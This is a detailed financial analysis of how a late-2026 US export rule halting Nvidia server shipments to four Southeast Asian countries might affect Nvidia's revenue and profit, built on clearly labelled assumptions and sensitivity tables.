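Aivres sells complete servers, so its $5.6 billion includes parts that Nvidia didn't make. The figure covers "technology", some of which may not have been AI equipment, and all of Southeast Asia, including countries outside the halt such as Vietnam and the Philippines. It may also overlap with Megaspeed's total. APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed got its Nvidia hardware through Aivres rather than directly from Nvidia. APH Networks is a minor site, and the Senate letter describes the chips as coming from Nvidia, but if APH is right, the two totals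 count many of the same machines.

According to a Wall Street Journal investigation reported by PC Gamer, Aivres bought 32 GB200 racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia and sold them to an Indonesian telecoms company, and a Chinese AI company eventually got them. At 130 kilowatts each, the racks would need only about four megawatts, so a sale of this size would barely show up in a national estimate.

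The New York Times found that Aivres's servers ultimately served Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, so the $5.6 billion already includes part of ByteDance's demand. An analyst who added a separate line for ByteDance would count that part twice.

OBON's $2.5 billion of servers were mentioned in a case against a founder of Supermicro, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. Fortune (2026) reports that federal prosecutors announced his arrest in March 2026 and accuse him of routing Supermicro's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The chief executive of Aperia, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, who Grunewald says is accused of running a smuggling operation, has also pleaded not guilty.

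Purchases by named companies are good evidence that billions of dollars' worth of equipment went to the region, but they are a poor guide to the total. Reporters and prosecutors look for suspicious buyers, so the news doesn't cover ordinary ones, such as a Malaysian bank or a Japanese cloud company that buys servers for its own use.

### Published estimates of the region's share

TrendForce's note cites a calculation for one of the four countries, Malaysia, whose $5.33 billion of imports equalled 13% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. The calculation divides a customs total by company sales. It implies quarterly revenue of about $41 billion, a level Nvidia passed in early 2025.

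The 13% figure overstates Nvidia's sales to Malaysian buyers, since the imports can include other makers' parts and goods that were later re-exported. It also leaves out Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. These errors work in opposite directions, but nothing suggests that they cancel out.

Emont and colleagues report that Nvidia had $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months to 26 July 2026, or 7% of its total. This figure comes from the China row of Nvidia's headquarters table, so it doesn't measure deliveries to the four countries. A Chinese company that rents machines in Johor isn't Nvidia's customer, so its spending doesn't appear in that row. Similarly, RiCloud AI, a Californian company with a Chinese parent, counts as an American customer in Nvidia's filings (Faisal 2026, *CBS Investigation*).

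### From Malaysian imports to Nvidia's revenue

The estimate for all four countries starts from the $5.33 billion. Only that figure and Nvidia's revenue are reported. The percentages are assumptions, chosen to be reasonable and easy to replace.

1. Treat the $5.33 billion as three months of imports, and assume that 75% of it was Nvidia's revenue, as in the invented Johor order. That leaves $4.0 billion.
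2. Assume that 80% was for buyers in Malaysia and that the rest left again in ordinary trade. That leaves $3.2 billion, or about 7% of Nvidia's $44.1 billion of revenue in the quarter ended 27 April 2025.
3. Assume that these purchases have doubled since then, which gives $6.4 billion. Nvidia's total sales have nearly tripled, but the spring of 2025 was probably inflated by early ordering.
4. Add a quarter for Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia together. The result is $8.0 billion.

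Nvidia's guidance for the quarter that began on 26 October 2026 is $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). The four countries would therefore account for about 6% of that amount.

The table shows what happens to the $8.0 billion when one assumption changes and the others stay where they are.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Result |
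|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's part of the customs value | 60% | 75% | 90% | $6.4bn to $9.6bn |
| Part for buyers in Malaysia | 60% | 80% | 100% | $6.0bn to $10.0bn |
| Purchases compared with spring 2025 | the same | double | 2.95 times | $4.0bn to $11.8bn |
| Addition for the other three countries | 10% | 25% | 50% | $7.0bn to $9.6bn |

The high figure for growth assumes that Malaysian purchases have grown as fast as Nvidia as a whole. The estimate would be $2.1 billion with all four assumptions at their low values and $21.2 billion with all four at their high values. It is unlikely that all four are wrong in the same direction.

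Power capacity gives some reason to prefer the lower half of the range. If $8.0 billion of Nvidia revenue is 75% of the value of the finished servers, the servers cost $10.7 billion. At $25 million per megawatt, they need about 430 megawatts every quarter, or 1.7 gigawatts a year. Newer servers probably cost more per megawatt, which would reduce the requirement, but it would still be a lot of new capacity for a region where one of the four countries has a few hundred megawatts in total. At $4 billion of Nvidia revenue, the requirement falls to about 215 megawatts a quarter.

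The larger Megaspeed figure suggests that this estimate may be too low. If one company really bought $2.25 billion of chips a quarter in 2024 and early 2025, it alone accounted for about the same share of Nvidia's sales then as this calculation gives the whole region today. Available power also limits only the servers that are running, so the calculation can miss those in a warehouse or on their way to China.

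On this evidence, deliveries to the four countries seem to be worth $4 billion to $12 billion a quarter, or about 3% to 9% of Nvidia's guidance. This is an estimate of deliveries, not losses, and it includes servers for exempt American companies. If those companies took half of an $8 billion total, only $4 billion would need a licence.

The estimate varies by almost $8 billion depending on the growth assumed since the spring of 2025, more than for any other factor. Malaysia's import figures for the three months before the halt would remove most of that uncertainty. Better information about server prices or deliveries to Thailand would help much less.

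## Judging whether held orders are delayed, redirected or cancelled

American cloud companies will probably get their held servers late, while servers meant for Chinese tenants are unlikely to ship as planned. Orders from Southeast Asian operators with local tenants depend on licences, and how quickly the US government will grant them is unclear. Even a cancelled order may cost Nvidia little, because other buyers were waiting months for the same chips in November 2026.

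The invented Johor order includes $30 million of Nvidia parts, and Nvidia hasn't yet booked the sale. If the order ships in March instead of December, Nvidia books the money a quarter later. If the buyer drops out and somebody else buys the chips, Nvidia still gets its $30 million. It loses the money only if it ends up selling fewer chips in total.

### What each kind of customer needs

The rule exempts American cloud companies with sites in the four countries, so their orders should resume once Nvidia and the server makers have the required reports ready, probably within weeks.

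The rule's control on tenants applies worldwide, so American operators with a large Chinese tenant aren't exempt. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the example of PaleBlueDot, a Californian company seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea. The site would serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Lenders are asking whether PaleBlueDot needs a licence, although South Korea isn't one of the five listed countries.

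A Southeast Asian operator needs a licence for every new advanced server, even if all its tenants are local. The online retailer Shopee and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL are among the region's biggest buyers of AI chips, according to *Middlemen emerge as ASEAN's No. 2 AI compute buyers* (Ho, 2026). Companies like these can show who owns them and what the chips are for, which should ease the bureau's worry about diversion, so they will probably get their servers, but late. Middlemen face a harder task because they may need one licence to receive a server and another to pass it on.

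Operators with large Chinese tenants need permission both for where the servers are going and for who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews their applications case by case, but the rule's stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips to train advanced models. An operator that wants to build a training cluster for ByteDance is asking for an exception to that purpose. Approvals would also be unpopular in Congress. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

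Case-by-case review leaves room for some approvals. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adopted the same standard for sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse those sales. Nvidia's revenue from customers with head offices in China more than doubled between the October 2025 and July 2026 quarters, which is consistent with some approvals, although the total also includes products that need no licence. A Chinese tenant may therefore have a better chance of approval with H200s than with newer chips.

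Nvidia had begun limiting this business before the rule came out. Its partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Meeting that quota wouldn't keep most operators below the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s. For example, a site with 2,000 H100s could meet the quota and still rent 980 of them to Chinese companies.

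Some operators could improve their chances by replacing their tenants. An operator in Johor that swapped ByteDance for a Malaysian bank would still need a licence for new servers, but its application would look much like YTL's. An American tenant might help more, since Morrison Foerster read the exemption as covering American "end users" as well as American recipients. Operators will need legal advice on whether a company that only rents chips counts as an end user.

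### Waiting for a licence

Under the general export regulations, the exporter usually applies through the bureau's online system, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application. The government has 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, but time spent waiting for more information doesn't count toward that limit.

If a server maker applied on 1 December and the review took the full 90 days, the answer would come on 1 March 2027. Nvidia's current quarter ends on 31 January. A sale could therefore slip into the next quarter even if the application succeeded.

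Nvidia waited longer for licences to sell the H20, its weaker chip for China. The government began granting them in August 2025, four months after it imposed the requirement. Much of the wait was due to a change of policy in Washington, so it is a poor guide to how long ordinary licence applications take. It is still a relevant comparison because the November rule is just as political.

The Commerce Department has offered little practical help. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a short press release that explains the rule's purpose and refers readers to its website, and the rule names two officials who will answer questions. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution", that nobody knew how to apply, and that the result was "sheer chaos in the region", according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia,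 Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

That complaint was about the licence that operators need by 17 February to keep serving large Chinese tenants. The confusion is understandable, because this kind of licence is new and operators have no earlier applications to copy. A server maker that wants to ship a machine to Malaysia is in a better position because, although Malaysia is new to the list, companies have for years applied for licences to ship advanced chips to other countries.

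Applicants still have to investigate their customers. According to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026), the rule presumes that an exporter knows of a forbidden use if a foreign data centre can't or won't disclose who owns it. An operator owned through several holding companies could spend weeks collecting documents before anyone files an application.

The bureau is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could change it afterwards. That gives some buyers a reason to wait instead of cancelling, but the licence requirement applies in the meantime.

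Nvidia seems unlikely to resume shipments early. TechSpot reported that the Financial Times' sources saw little sign of the looser enforcement that some in the industry had hoped Jensen Huang's return as chief executive would bring. Nvidia had also warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

A local operator with a straightforward application could plausibly receive its servers in March or April 2027. This estimate is based on the general time limit and the state of preparations in early December, and a slow start at the bureau could easily add months.

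### Selling the chips to other buyers

Nvidia was short of supply when the rule arrived. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said she expected strong results to continue because demand far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Other evidence supports her claim, though she had an incentive to reassure investors.

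New orders for the B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive in late November, and orders for the GB300, which combines similar chips with Nvidia's own processors, were taking 14 to 26 weeks. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, attributes these figures to the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, which got them from supply chain sources. JPMorgan estimated that cloud providers held only two to three weeks' stock of AI chips, and it expected no meaningful addition to production capacity before early 2028, EconoTimes reported. The names of the buyers in the queue aren't public, but cloud providers with so little stock have an obvious reason to take chips early.

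A long order queue can absorb many cancellations. If the four countries account for 6% of orders in a 26-week queue and all of those orders are cancelled, the wait shrinks by about a week and a half and Nvidia's factories stay just as busy. This estimate is rough because part of the 26 weeks is production time and the region's share of B300 orders may be well above 6%.

Rental prices are less encouraging. Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity, put the rent for a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7%. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that operators in Asia-Pacific had excess capacity meant for Chinese customers and were trying to place it in the United States and Western Europe. Jain expected prices to keep falling.

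Even so, the November rent was 58% higher than a year earlier, when it was $4.55. Asia can also have a surplus of running machines while new chips are in short supply, since a customer in Texas may not want to rent servers in Johor. But if many American customers do rent from Asian operators, they may buy fewer new servers, and Nvidia could lose sales that nobody would connect with Southeast Asia.

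How easily Nvidia can redirect an order also depends on how far production has gone. Chips that haven't left Nvidia can go to almost any customer. A standard eight-chip server can usually move to another data centre with some changes to its networking, storage and software. A 72-chip rack needs liquid cooling and a heavy power supply, so the new buyer must have a suitable site ready. By that stage, the server maker usually has to find the buyer.

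Long waits for B300s should make held B300 servers fairly easy to sell to other buyers. Servers that have already reached Malaysia are harder to resell there because the resale needs a licence.

### What the resale listings show

CNBC reported on 25 November that sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia processors, including thousands of B300s. Its three sources included Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware. As Stan relays the report, Duhamel and one of the others said the surge was a direct result of the rule, and one seller had told GPU Mart the same. The two unnamed sources said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

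The listings are good evidence that some owners or buyers no longer expected to use their chips as planned. They appeared within a week of the rule taking effect, long before a licence review could have finished, so these sellers had apparently decided against applying for a licence.

Broker listings don't show how many orders buyers cancelled, because a listing isn't a sale and several brokers may advertise the same batch. The report doesn't establish whether the chips were in a warehouse, already running, or still on order from a server maker.

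Nvidia has already been paid for a B300 that an operator resells from its own warehouse, so the resale brings Nvidia no new revenue and may replace a purchase of a new chip. If a buyer instead gives up an order that Nvidia hasn't filled, Nvidia can sell the chip to the next customer at full price.

The quantities are small by Nvidia's standards. Assuming sellers offered 5,000 B300s at $50,000 each, the total would be $250 million, or about 0.2% of Nvidia's $130 billion guidance for the quarter.

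In China, by contrast, prices rose. A B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen in late November, Stan reported. Cheap surplus chips elsewhere in Asia and scarce ones in China make smuggling more profitable, which won't help honest operators convince the bureau that their servers will stay where they are.

### The Aolani loan

Aolani Cloud is a Singapore neocloud, a company that buys AI chips and rents out the computing power. In November 2026 it was inviting banks to join a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia. ByteDance would use the chips remotely. DBS, a Singapore bank, was arranging the loan.

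Two days after the bureau released the rule, bankers had stopped work on the deal. According to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026), bankers at five lenders considering the loan had discussed pulling out or not joining because they feared breaking the new rule. DBS declined to comment. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its lenders so the project could go ahead in full compliance.

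The Financial Times reported on 26 November that some bankers who had already agreed to finance the project had stopped providing about $500 million of credit, and that ByteDance might withdraw. The two figures almost certainly refer to the same loan, but the reports differ on how firmly the banks had committed to it. This matters to Aolani because a bank can drop a deal it is still considering much more easily than one it has signed.

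According to Faisal, banks were reassessing the loan by 29 November, but nobody had reported it cancelled. It was on hold, with both the lenders and the main tenant in doubt.

As a Singaporean company taking delivery in Malaysia, Aolani needs a licence whatever the chips are for. ByteDance might argue that it needs the chips to recommend videos on TikTok, since the control on tenants doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, but that wouldn't exempt Aolani.

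If the $480 million covered the full price of the servers and Nvidia's parts made up 75% of that, as in the Johor example, Nvidia's share would be $360 million, or 0.3% of its quarterly guidance. The order could be larger, because lenders often finance only part of a purchase. Aolani was still raising the money, so it may not have placed a firm order. In that case, the freeze stopped a future sale, and the servers were not among those Nvidia held back.

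### Credit for other operators

Bloomberg reported on 25 November that four loans worth about $7.8 billion in total, including Aolani's, faced delays, extra checks or missing lenders. The table also includes a loan to Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud backed by Nokia, Nvidia and the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison.

| Borrower | Loan | Site | Chinese tenant named | Reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
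| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6bn | Malaysia | ByteDance | Some lenders holding off |
| Aolani | $480m | Malaysia | ByteDance | Work paused |
| Digital Halo | $372m | Malaysia | Alibaba | One bank has declined |
| Thai project | $300m | Thailand | Tencent | Delayed or under review |
| Zankore | $3.1bn | Indonesia | None | Signed, nothing drawn |

Bridge's borrowing for data centre facilities makes up 85% of the $7.8 billion, and much of that money may go on buildings and power, so the total is not an estimate of lost chip sales. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms on US chip exports to the Bridge loan. The terms make Bridge responsible for complying with the export rules, and a breach could let the lenders declare a default.

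Zankore's loan would pay for chips more directly, and its troubles began before the rule. *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the banks that underwrote the loan missed their end-of-October target for selling parts of the debt to other lenders. Nvidia had agreed to buy up to 100 megawatts of any computing capacity that Zankore couldn't sell, but the terms weren't final. The rule then gave lenders a new worry, because Nvidia's promise is worth much less if the chips can't legally enter Indonesia.

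Lenders may now ask borrowers to show a US licence before they draw money to buy chips, Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters. Borrowers would then have to wait first for the licence and then for the loan. Bankers in Singapore expected loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow by six to twelve months. An operator that waits that long may still have to pay for reserved power, construction and interest, so the delay can lead to a cancelled order. Two of Reuters' sources said lenders might cancel a signed but undrawn loan if the borrower failed to get a licence.

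Banks are still lending to data centres in general. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for them between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, AsiaOne reported. Operators with Chinese tenants are the most likely to lose their loans and the least likely to get licences, so an estimate of Nvidia's losses should count their orders once and not add a separate loss for the credit freeze.

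## Working out the effect on Nvidia's quarterly revenue and profit

On plausible assumptions, the halt in shipments puts about $1.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue at risk in the quarter ending 31 January 2027. That is 1% of the sales the company expects for the quarter. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the calculation is more useful for showing what would have to be true for the loss to be large than for estimating the loss.

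The calculation starts from Nvidia's results of 17 November 2026. Revenue for the quarter ended 25 October was $115.8 billion, about twice the figure of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Gross margin was 74.8% and net income was $65.3 billion, or $2.70 a share. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, a range of $126.1 billion to $133.9 billion.

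The guidance includes an extra week and assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). The extra week makes the quarter 98 days instead of 91. At the same daily rate, a 91-day quarter would bring in about $120.7 billion, so underlying growth from the October quarter is about 4%, compared with 12% before adjusting for the extra week.

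Sales to China could hide the cost of the stop, because Nvidia's guidance doesn't include them. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data-centre products, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, to China in the October quarter, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*, in the newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026). Similar sales this quarter would more than cover a loss of $1.3 billion in Southeast Asia. So even if Nvidia reports revenue of $130 billion in February, the stop may still have reduced its sales.

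### Whether the guidance allows for the rule

Nvidia's managers almost certainly knew about the November rule when they gave the forecast, because it had been public for a day. Investors knew about it too, and hours before the results, *Nvidia earnings in focus* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that analysts would be watching the guidance and Nvidia's chip sales in Asia, particularly Singapore.

It is less clear that the managers lowered the forecast because of the halt. The forecast's reported terms mention China but not the four countries. According to *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an abridged Chinese transcript on the finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网), Colette Kress said on the earnings call that the outlook for fiscal 2028 took account of how ready data centres were, how strong and lasting demand was, and whether customers could raise the money. Export licences aren't on that list, although a cautious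 view of customers' financing might cover some of the same orders. The article's introduction describes the new rule as a continuing uncertainty for the company.

It is safer to assume that the $130 billion forecast doesn't already allow for the rule, because Nvidia named the one market it had excluded and the halt became public nine days after the forecast. An investor who assumes that the forecast does allow for the rule shouldn't subtract the loss again.

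The best evidence since then comes from Kress, who returned to being only the finance chief after 11 days in charge (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress speaks up about recent leadership tumult*). She spoke at a UBS conference on 1 December, five days after news of the halt. AsiaOne's *Nvidia CFO says 'everything is intact' as CEO Huang denies sharing secrets* (2026) described her as upbeat about the outlook despite the tighter export controls. According to EconoTimes, she has also reaffirmed the forecast of about 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which starts on 1 February 2027.

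Kress can see the order book, so her confidence makes a loss of $5 billion or $10 billion in one quarter look unlikely. It is weak evidence against a loss of $1.3 billion, because a forecast with a $7.8 billion range can stay "intact" after a loss that small.

Nvidia's quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, known as Form 10-Q, would normally help because it contains notes on inventory, purchase commitments and legal risks. Nvidia usually files it on the day of its results, but this time the company held it back and announced on 4 December that it would miss the deadline. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* that the reason was material weaknesses in Nvidia's financial controls, which are flaws serious enough that a large accounting error could go unnoticed.

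Nvidia expected to file its quarterly report within a five-day extension and said it knew of no misstatement in its past accounts, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). Nvidia had not filed by 7 December. The report's sales figures will stop at 25 October, more than three weeks before the rule took effect, so any useful information will be in the notes about later events.

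The late-filing notice is also relevant to the quarter's $115.8 billion in revenue. Second Order by TKN reports that Nvidia is re-examining certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan for compliance with US rules and any effect on its accounts. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $30.3 billion of the quarter's revenue, or 26%. The newsletter gives no value for the shipments under review, which could be a tiny part of that $30.3 billion.

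### When Nvidia books the sale

Under US accounting rules, a company records revenue when control of the goods passes to its customer. Control has usually passed once the customer has the goods, owes the money and bears the risk of loss. Nvidia can therefore record a sale to a server maker before the server is built.

In the hypothetical Johor order, suppose Nvidia delivers its parts to the server maker on 2 November and the maker finishes the machines on 27 November, a day after the halt became public. By then, Nvidia has already booked its $30 million in the current quarter.

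Any loss to Nvidia depends on the server maker's next order. If the maker planned to buy another $30 million of parts in January and now needs fewer, Nvidia loses revenue in the current quarter. If it planned to buy them in February, the loss falls in the following quarter.

A server maker that has four weeks of Nvidia parts in stock or in production could keep Nvidia's revenue unchanged until about Christmas. It might also pay Nvidia late while waiting for its own customer to pay, which would reduce Nvidia's cash but not its revenue.

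Some losses would come sooner. Where Nvidia sells directly to an operator in the four countries, a blocked delivery stops the sale at once. If Nvidia agreed to take parts back from a server maker or credit it for them, Nvidia would have to subtract the expected returns from its revenue. Neither Nvidia nor any server maker has announced such an arrangement, and server makers have little reason to return chips that are in short supply.

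The calculation below leaves out these delays and assumes the halt began reducing Nvidia's revenue on 26 November. This overstates the effect on the current quarter, though some of the difference will appear in the next one.

### The formula

Revenue at risk = guided revenue × share delivered to the four countries × share not exempt × part of the quarter affected × share not redirected

The table works through it one step at a time. Only the guided revenue comes from Nvidia. The other inputs are illustrative.

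| Step | Input | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Guided revenue | $130bn | $130bn |
| Share delivered to the four countries | 5% | $6.5bn |
| Share not exempt | 60% | $3.9bn |
| Part of the quarter affected | 67 of 98 days | $2.7bn |
| Share not redirected | 50% | $1.3bn |

The 5% is inside the range of 3% to 9% estimated earlier from customs records and power capacity.

The 60% figure is based on the assumption, for which there is little evidence, that two-fifths of the region's equipment is for exempt American companies. Fortune (2025) reported in August that, according to Nvidia, customers based in the United States accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre computing revenue it billed to Singapore. Most of the goods behind those invoices went elsewhere, so the 99% is for a different set of machines. If the same share did apply to deliveries in the region, almost every order would be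 exempt and the revenue at risk would fall to about $22 million.

The exemption helps this quarter's results only if the American orders ship by 31 January. If Nvidia stopped all the shipments on 26 November and released the exempt servers in mid-December, the server makers would have six weeks to catch up, and the quarter would probably end with no loss on those orders. If the paperwork took until February, this quarter's revenue would exclude those orders even though nobody had cancelled them.

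The 67 days run from 26 November to 31 January, inclusive. Dividing them by 98 assumes that Nvidia's sales to the region arrive evenly through the quarter and that the orders needing licences stay blocked until the quarter ends. The second assumption fits a licence review that can take 90 days.

The last input is the share of blocked chips that no other customer takes in time. Half is a cautious figure when the wait for a B300 is 26 to 40 weeks, but a long queue doesn't guarantee a quick sale. Nvidia said on its November call that it gives priority to customers whose buildings and money are ready, so a blocked chip would go to the next buyer who can install it, not necessarily the next in line.

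Multiplying the shares also assumes they are independent, which isn't quite true. The orders that are hardest to license are mostly for large training clusters with Chinese tenants, and these use the newest chips, which other buyers want most. The non-exempt orders may therefore be easier than average to redirect.

### How large the loss could get

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most. The other inputs stay at the values in the first table.

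| Input | Low | High | Revenue at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share delivered to the four countries | 3% | 9% | $0.8bn to $2.4bn |
| Share not exempt | 30% | 100% | $0.7bn to $2.2bn |
| Days affected | 39 | 74 | $0.8bn to $1.5bn |
| Share not redirected | 10% | 100% | $0.3bn to $2.7bn |

The 39-day figure allows for a four-week delay before the stop reaches Nvidia's own sales. The 74-day figure counts from 19 November, when the licence requirement took effect. Neither changes the answer much. Redirection affects it most, and the estimate of redirection is a judgement about the chip market that has little to do with Southeast Asia.

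No single change in the assumptions takes the loss past $3.9 billion, the margin on either side of Nvidia's guidance. With the exemption and redirection as in the first table, the loss would reach that amount only if the four countries received 14.6% of Nvidia's sales, which is well above the top of the estimated range.

If no buyers are exempt and no chips are redirected, the threshold falls sharply, and a share of about 4.4% is enough to put $3.9 billion at risk. Nvidia would probably struggle to reach the middle of its forecast if it has stopped every shipment until February and no other customer takes the chips this quarter. Either condition is possible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the waiting times for new orders.

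Here are three complete cases:

| | Mild | Central | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share delivered to the four countries | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Share not exempt | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Days affected | 39 | 67 | 67 |
| Share not redirected | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Revenue at risk | $0.3bn | $1.3bn | $6.4bn |
| Share of guidance | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

In the severe case, Nvidia's quarterly revenue would be $123.6 billion, $2.5 billion below the bottom of its forecast. This assumes that the region's share is at the top of the range and that every blocked chip goes unsold. The mild case is more plausible because it assumes only a short delay and that Nvidia sells three-quarters of the chips to other buyers.

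If the rule applied for all of fiscal 2028 and the other inputs stayed at their central values, Nvidia would lose about $11 billion in revenue, or 1.5%. This assumes that revenue would otherwise grow 75%, from about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 to about $741 billion. With the loss, growth would be 72%. The fiscal 2027 figure takes the first two quarters from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* and assumes Nvidia meets its guidance.

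That is about half of what Nvidia added to its outlook on 17 November, when it raised its growth forecast from 70% to 75%. EconoTimes reports that management attributed the increase to rising demand and more support from suppliers. A year also gives Nvidia more time to find other buyers, so assuming that it can't redirect half of the chips is probably too pessimistic.

### From lost revenue to lost profit

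Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% this quarter, which Kress described as the low point before a recovery to 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028. At the midpoint of 71.5%, losing $1.33 billion of sales reduces gross profit by about $950 million. The other $380 million is the cost of making the chips.

Operating expenses, such as engineers' salaries, would hardly change over a few weeks, so operating profit would also fall by about $950 million. Assuming a tax rate of 17%, net income would fall by about $790 million. Nvidia had roughly 24.2 billion shares in its October results, so the drop comes to about three cents a share, compared with the $2.70 a share it earned that quarter.

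Nvidia could also take an inventory charge of up to $380 million. If it has made the chips and can't sell them by 31 January, it keeps them in its accounts as inventory, valued at what they cost. It has to write that value down if it expects to sell them for less than cost or not at all. A complete write-down would add $380 million to the $950 million of lost operating profit, for a total reduction of $1.33 billion, the same amount as the missing revenue.

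Even a write-down that large would lower the quarter's gross margin by only about 0.3 percentage points, from 71.5% to 71.2%, and it is unlikely. If the B300 earns the company's average margin, Nvidia would have to cut its price by more than 70% before it sold for less than it cost to make. B300 rents fell by 7% in November, which is far too little to cause such a cut.

Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers reached $390 billion in the October quarter, according to 东方财富网. Nvidia must generally honour these orders for components and manufacturing even if its own sales disappoint. The $380 million in the central case is about a thousandth of that total, so the halt alone shouldn't leave Nvidia with parts it can't use. A general fall in demand for AI chips could, but any resulting charge would have little to do with the four countries.

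The formula also leaves out Nvidia's guarantees, which total $118 billion. Some support neoclouds, although Nvidia owes nothing unless certain conditions are met. For example, Nvidia has offered to buy unsold computing capacity from Zankore in Indonesia. If the rule kept an operator from finding tenants, Nvidia could have to pay for capacity as well as lose chip sales. Most of this risk is at sites that are already running, because a data centre that never receives its chips has no capacity to sell.

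### The H20 licence requirement of April 2025

Nvidia has faced a sudden licence requirement before. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20, its weaker chip for China. Six days later Nvidia announced that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. The quarter ended on 27 April, so it had to finalise its accounts soon afterwards.

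The table compares that estimate with what Nvidia later reported.

| H20 figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| First estimate of the charge, 15 April 2025 | up to $5.5bn |
| Charge recorded in the April quarter | $4.5bn |
| Sales in the April quarter before the requirement | $4.6bn |
| Further sales that Nvidia couldn't ship that quarter | $2.5bn |
| Sales it expected to lose in the July quarter | about $8.0bn |
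| Fall in H20 revenue from the April to the July quarter | $4.0bn |

The charge was $1 billion lower than Nvidia first estimated because the company reused some of the materials. Nvidia's estimate, made within a week, was more than a fifth too high even though the company owned the inventory.

The last two rows measure different things. The $8.0 billion is what Nvidia thought it would have sold in the July quarter without the requirement. The $4.0 billion, from *Q2 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*, is the fall in actual sales between two quarters, and the requirement had already reduced sales in the first. Measuring the cost by the fall in sales would therefore have captured only half of it.

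The part of the formula that counts days would have underestimated the H20 sales Nvidia lost. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the 72 days before the requirement. At the same daily rate, it would have sold another $1.2 billion in the remaining 19 days of the quarter, but it reported that it couldn't ship $2.5 billion, about twice as much. Deliveries had evidently been due to speed up towards the end of the quarter.

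The same thing could happen in Southeast Asia, where one large operator can fill a building in a few weeks. If the blocked orders are twice as concentrated after 26 November as the formula assumes, the central case rises from $1.3 billion to $2.7 billion. That is still inside the $3.9 billion margin, but it shows that the estimate is not precise to a tenth of a billion dollars.

The charge is a much worse guide, because Nvidia designed the H20 only for China. American buyers could get better chips, so few customers outside China wanted it. In the formula, the share not redirected was close to 100%. Nvidia did sell about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the July quarter, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge, but most of the stock had no other buyer. The charge also covered parts that Nvidia had ordered for later quarters, which is why it was larger than the $2.5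 billion of sales lost in the first quarter.

The servers held in November 2026 contain the same chips that Nvidia sells in the United States and Japan. Nvidia would take a charge like the one for the H20 only if the rule left it with billions of dollars of chips that no other customers wanted. None of the reports up to 7 December mentions such a charge.

The H20 case also shows that a good quarter can hide a large loss of sales. Nvidia had forecast revenue of $43 billion for the April 2025 quarter, plus or minus 2%, and reported $44.1 billion despite the $2.5 billion it couldn't ship. It beat its forecast again in the July quarter, but it had already lowered that forecast to account for lost H20 sales.

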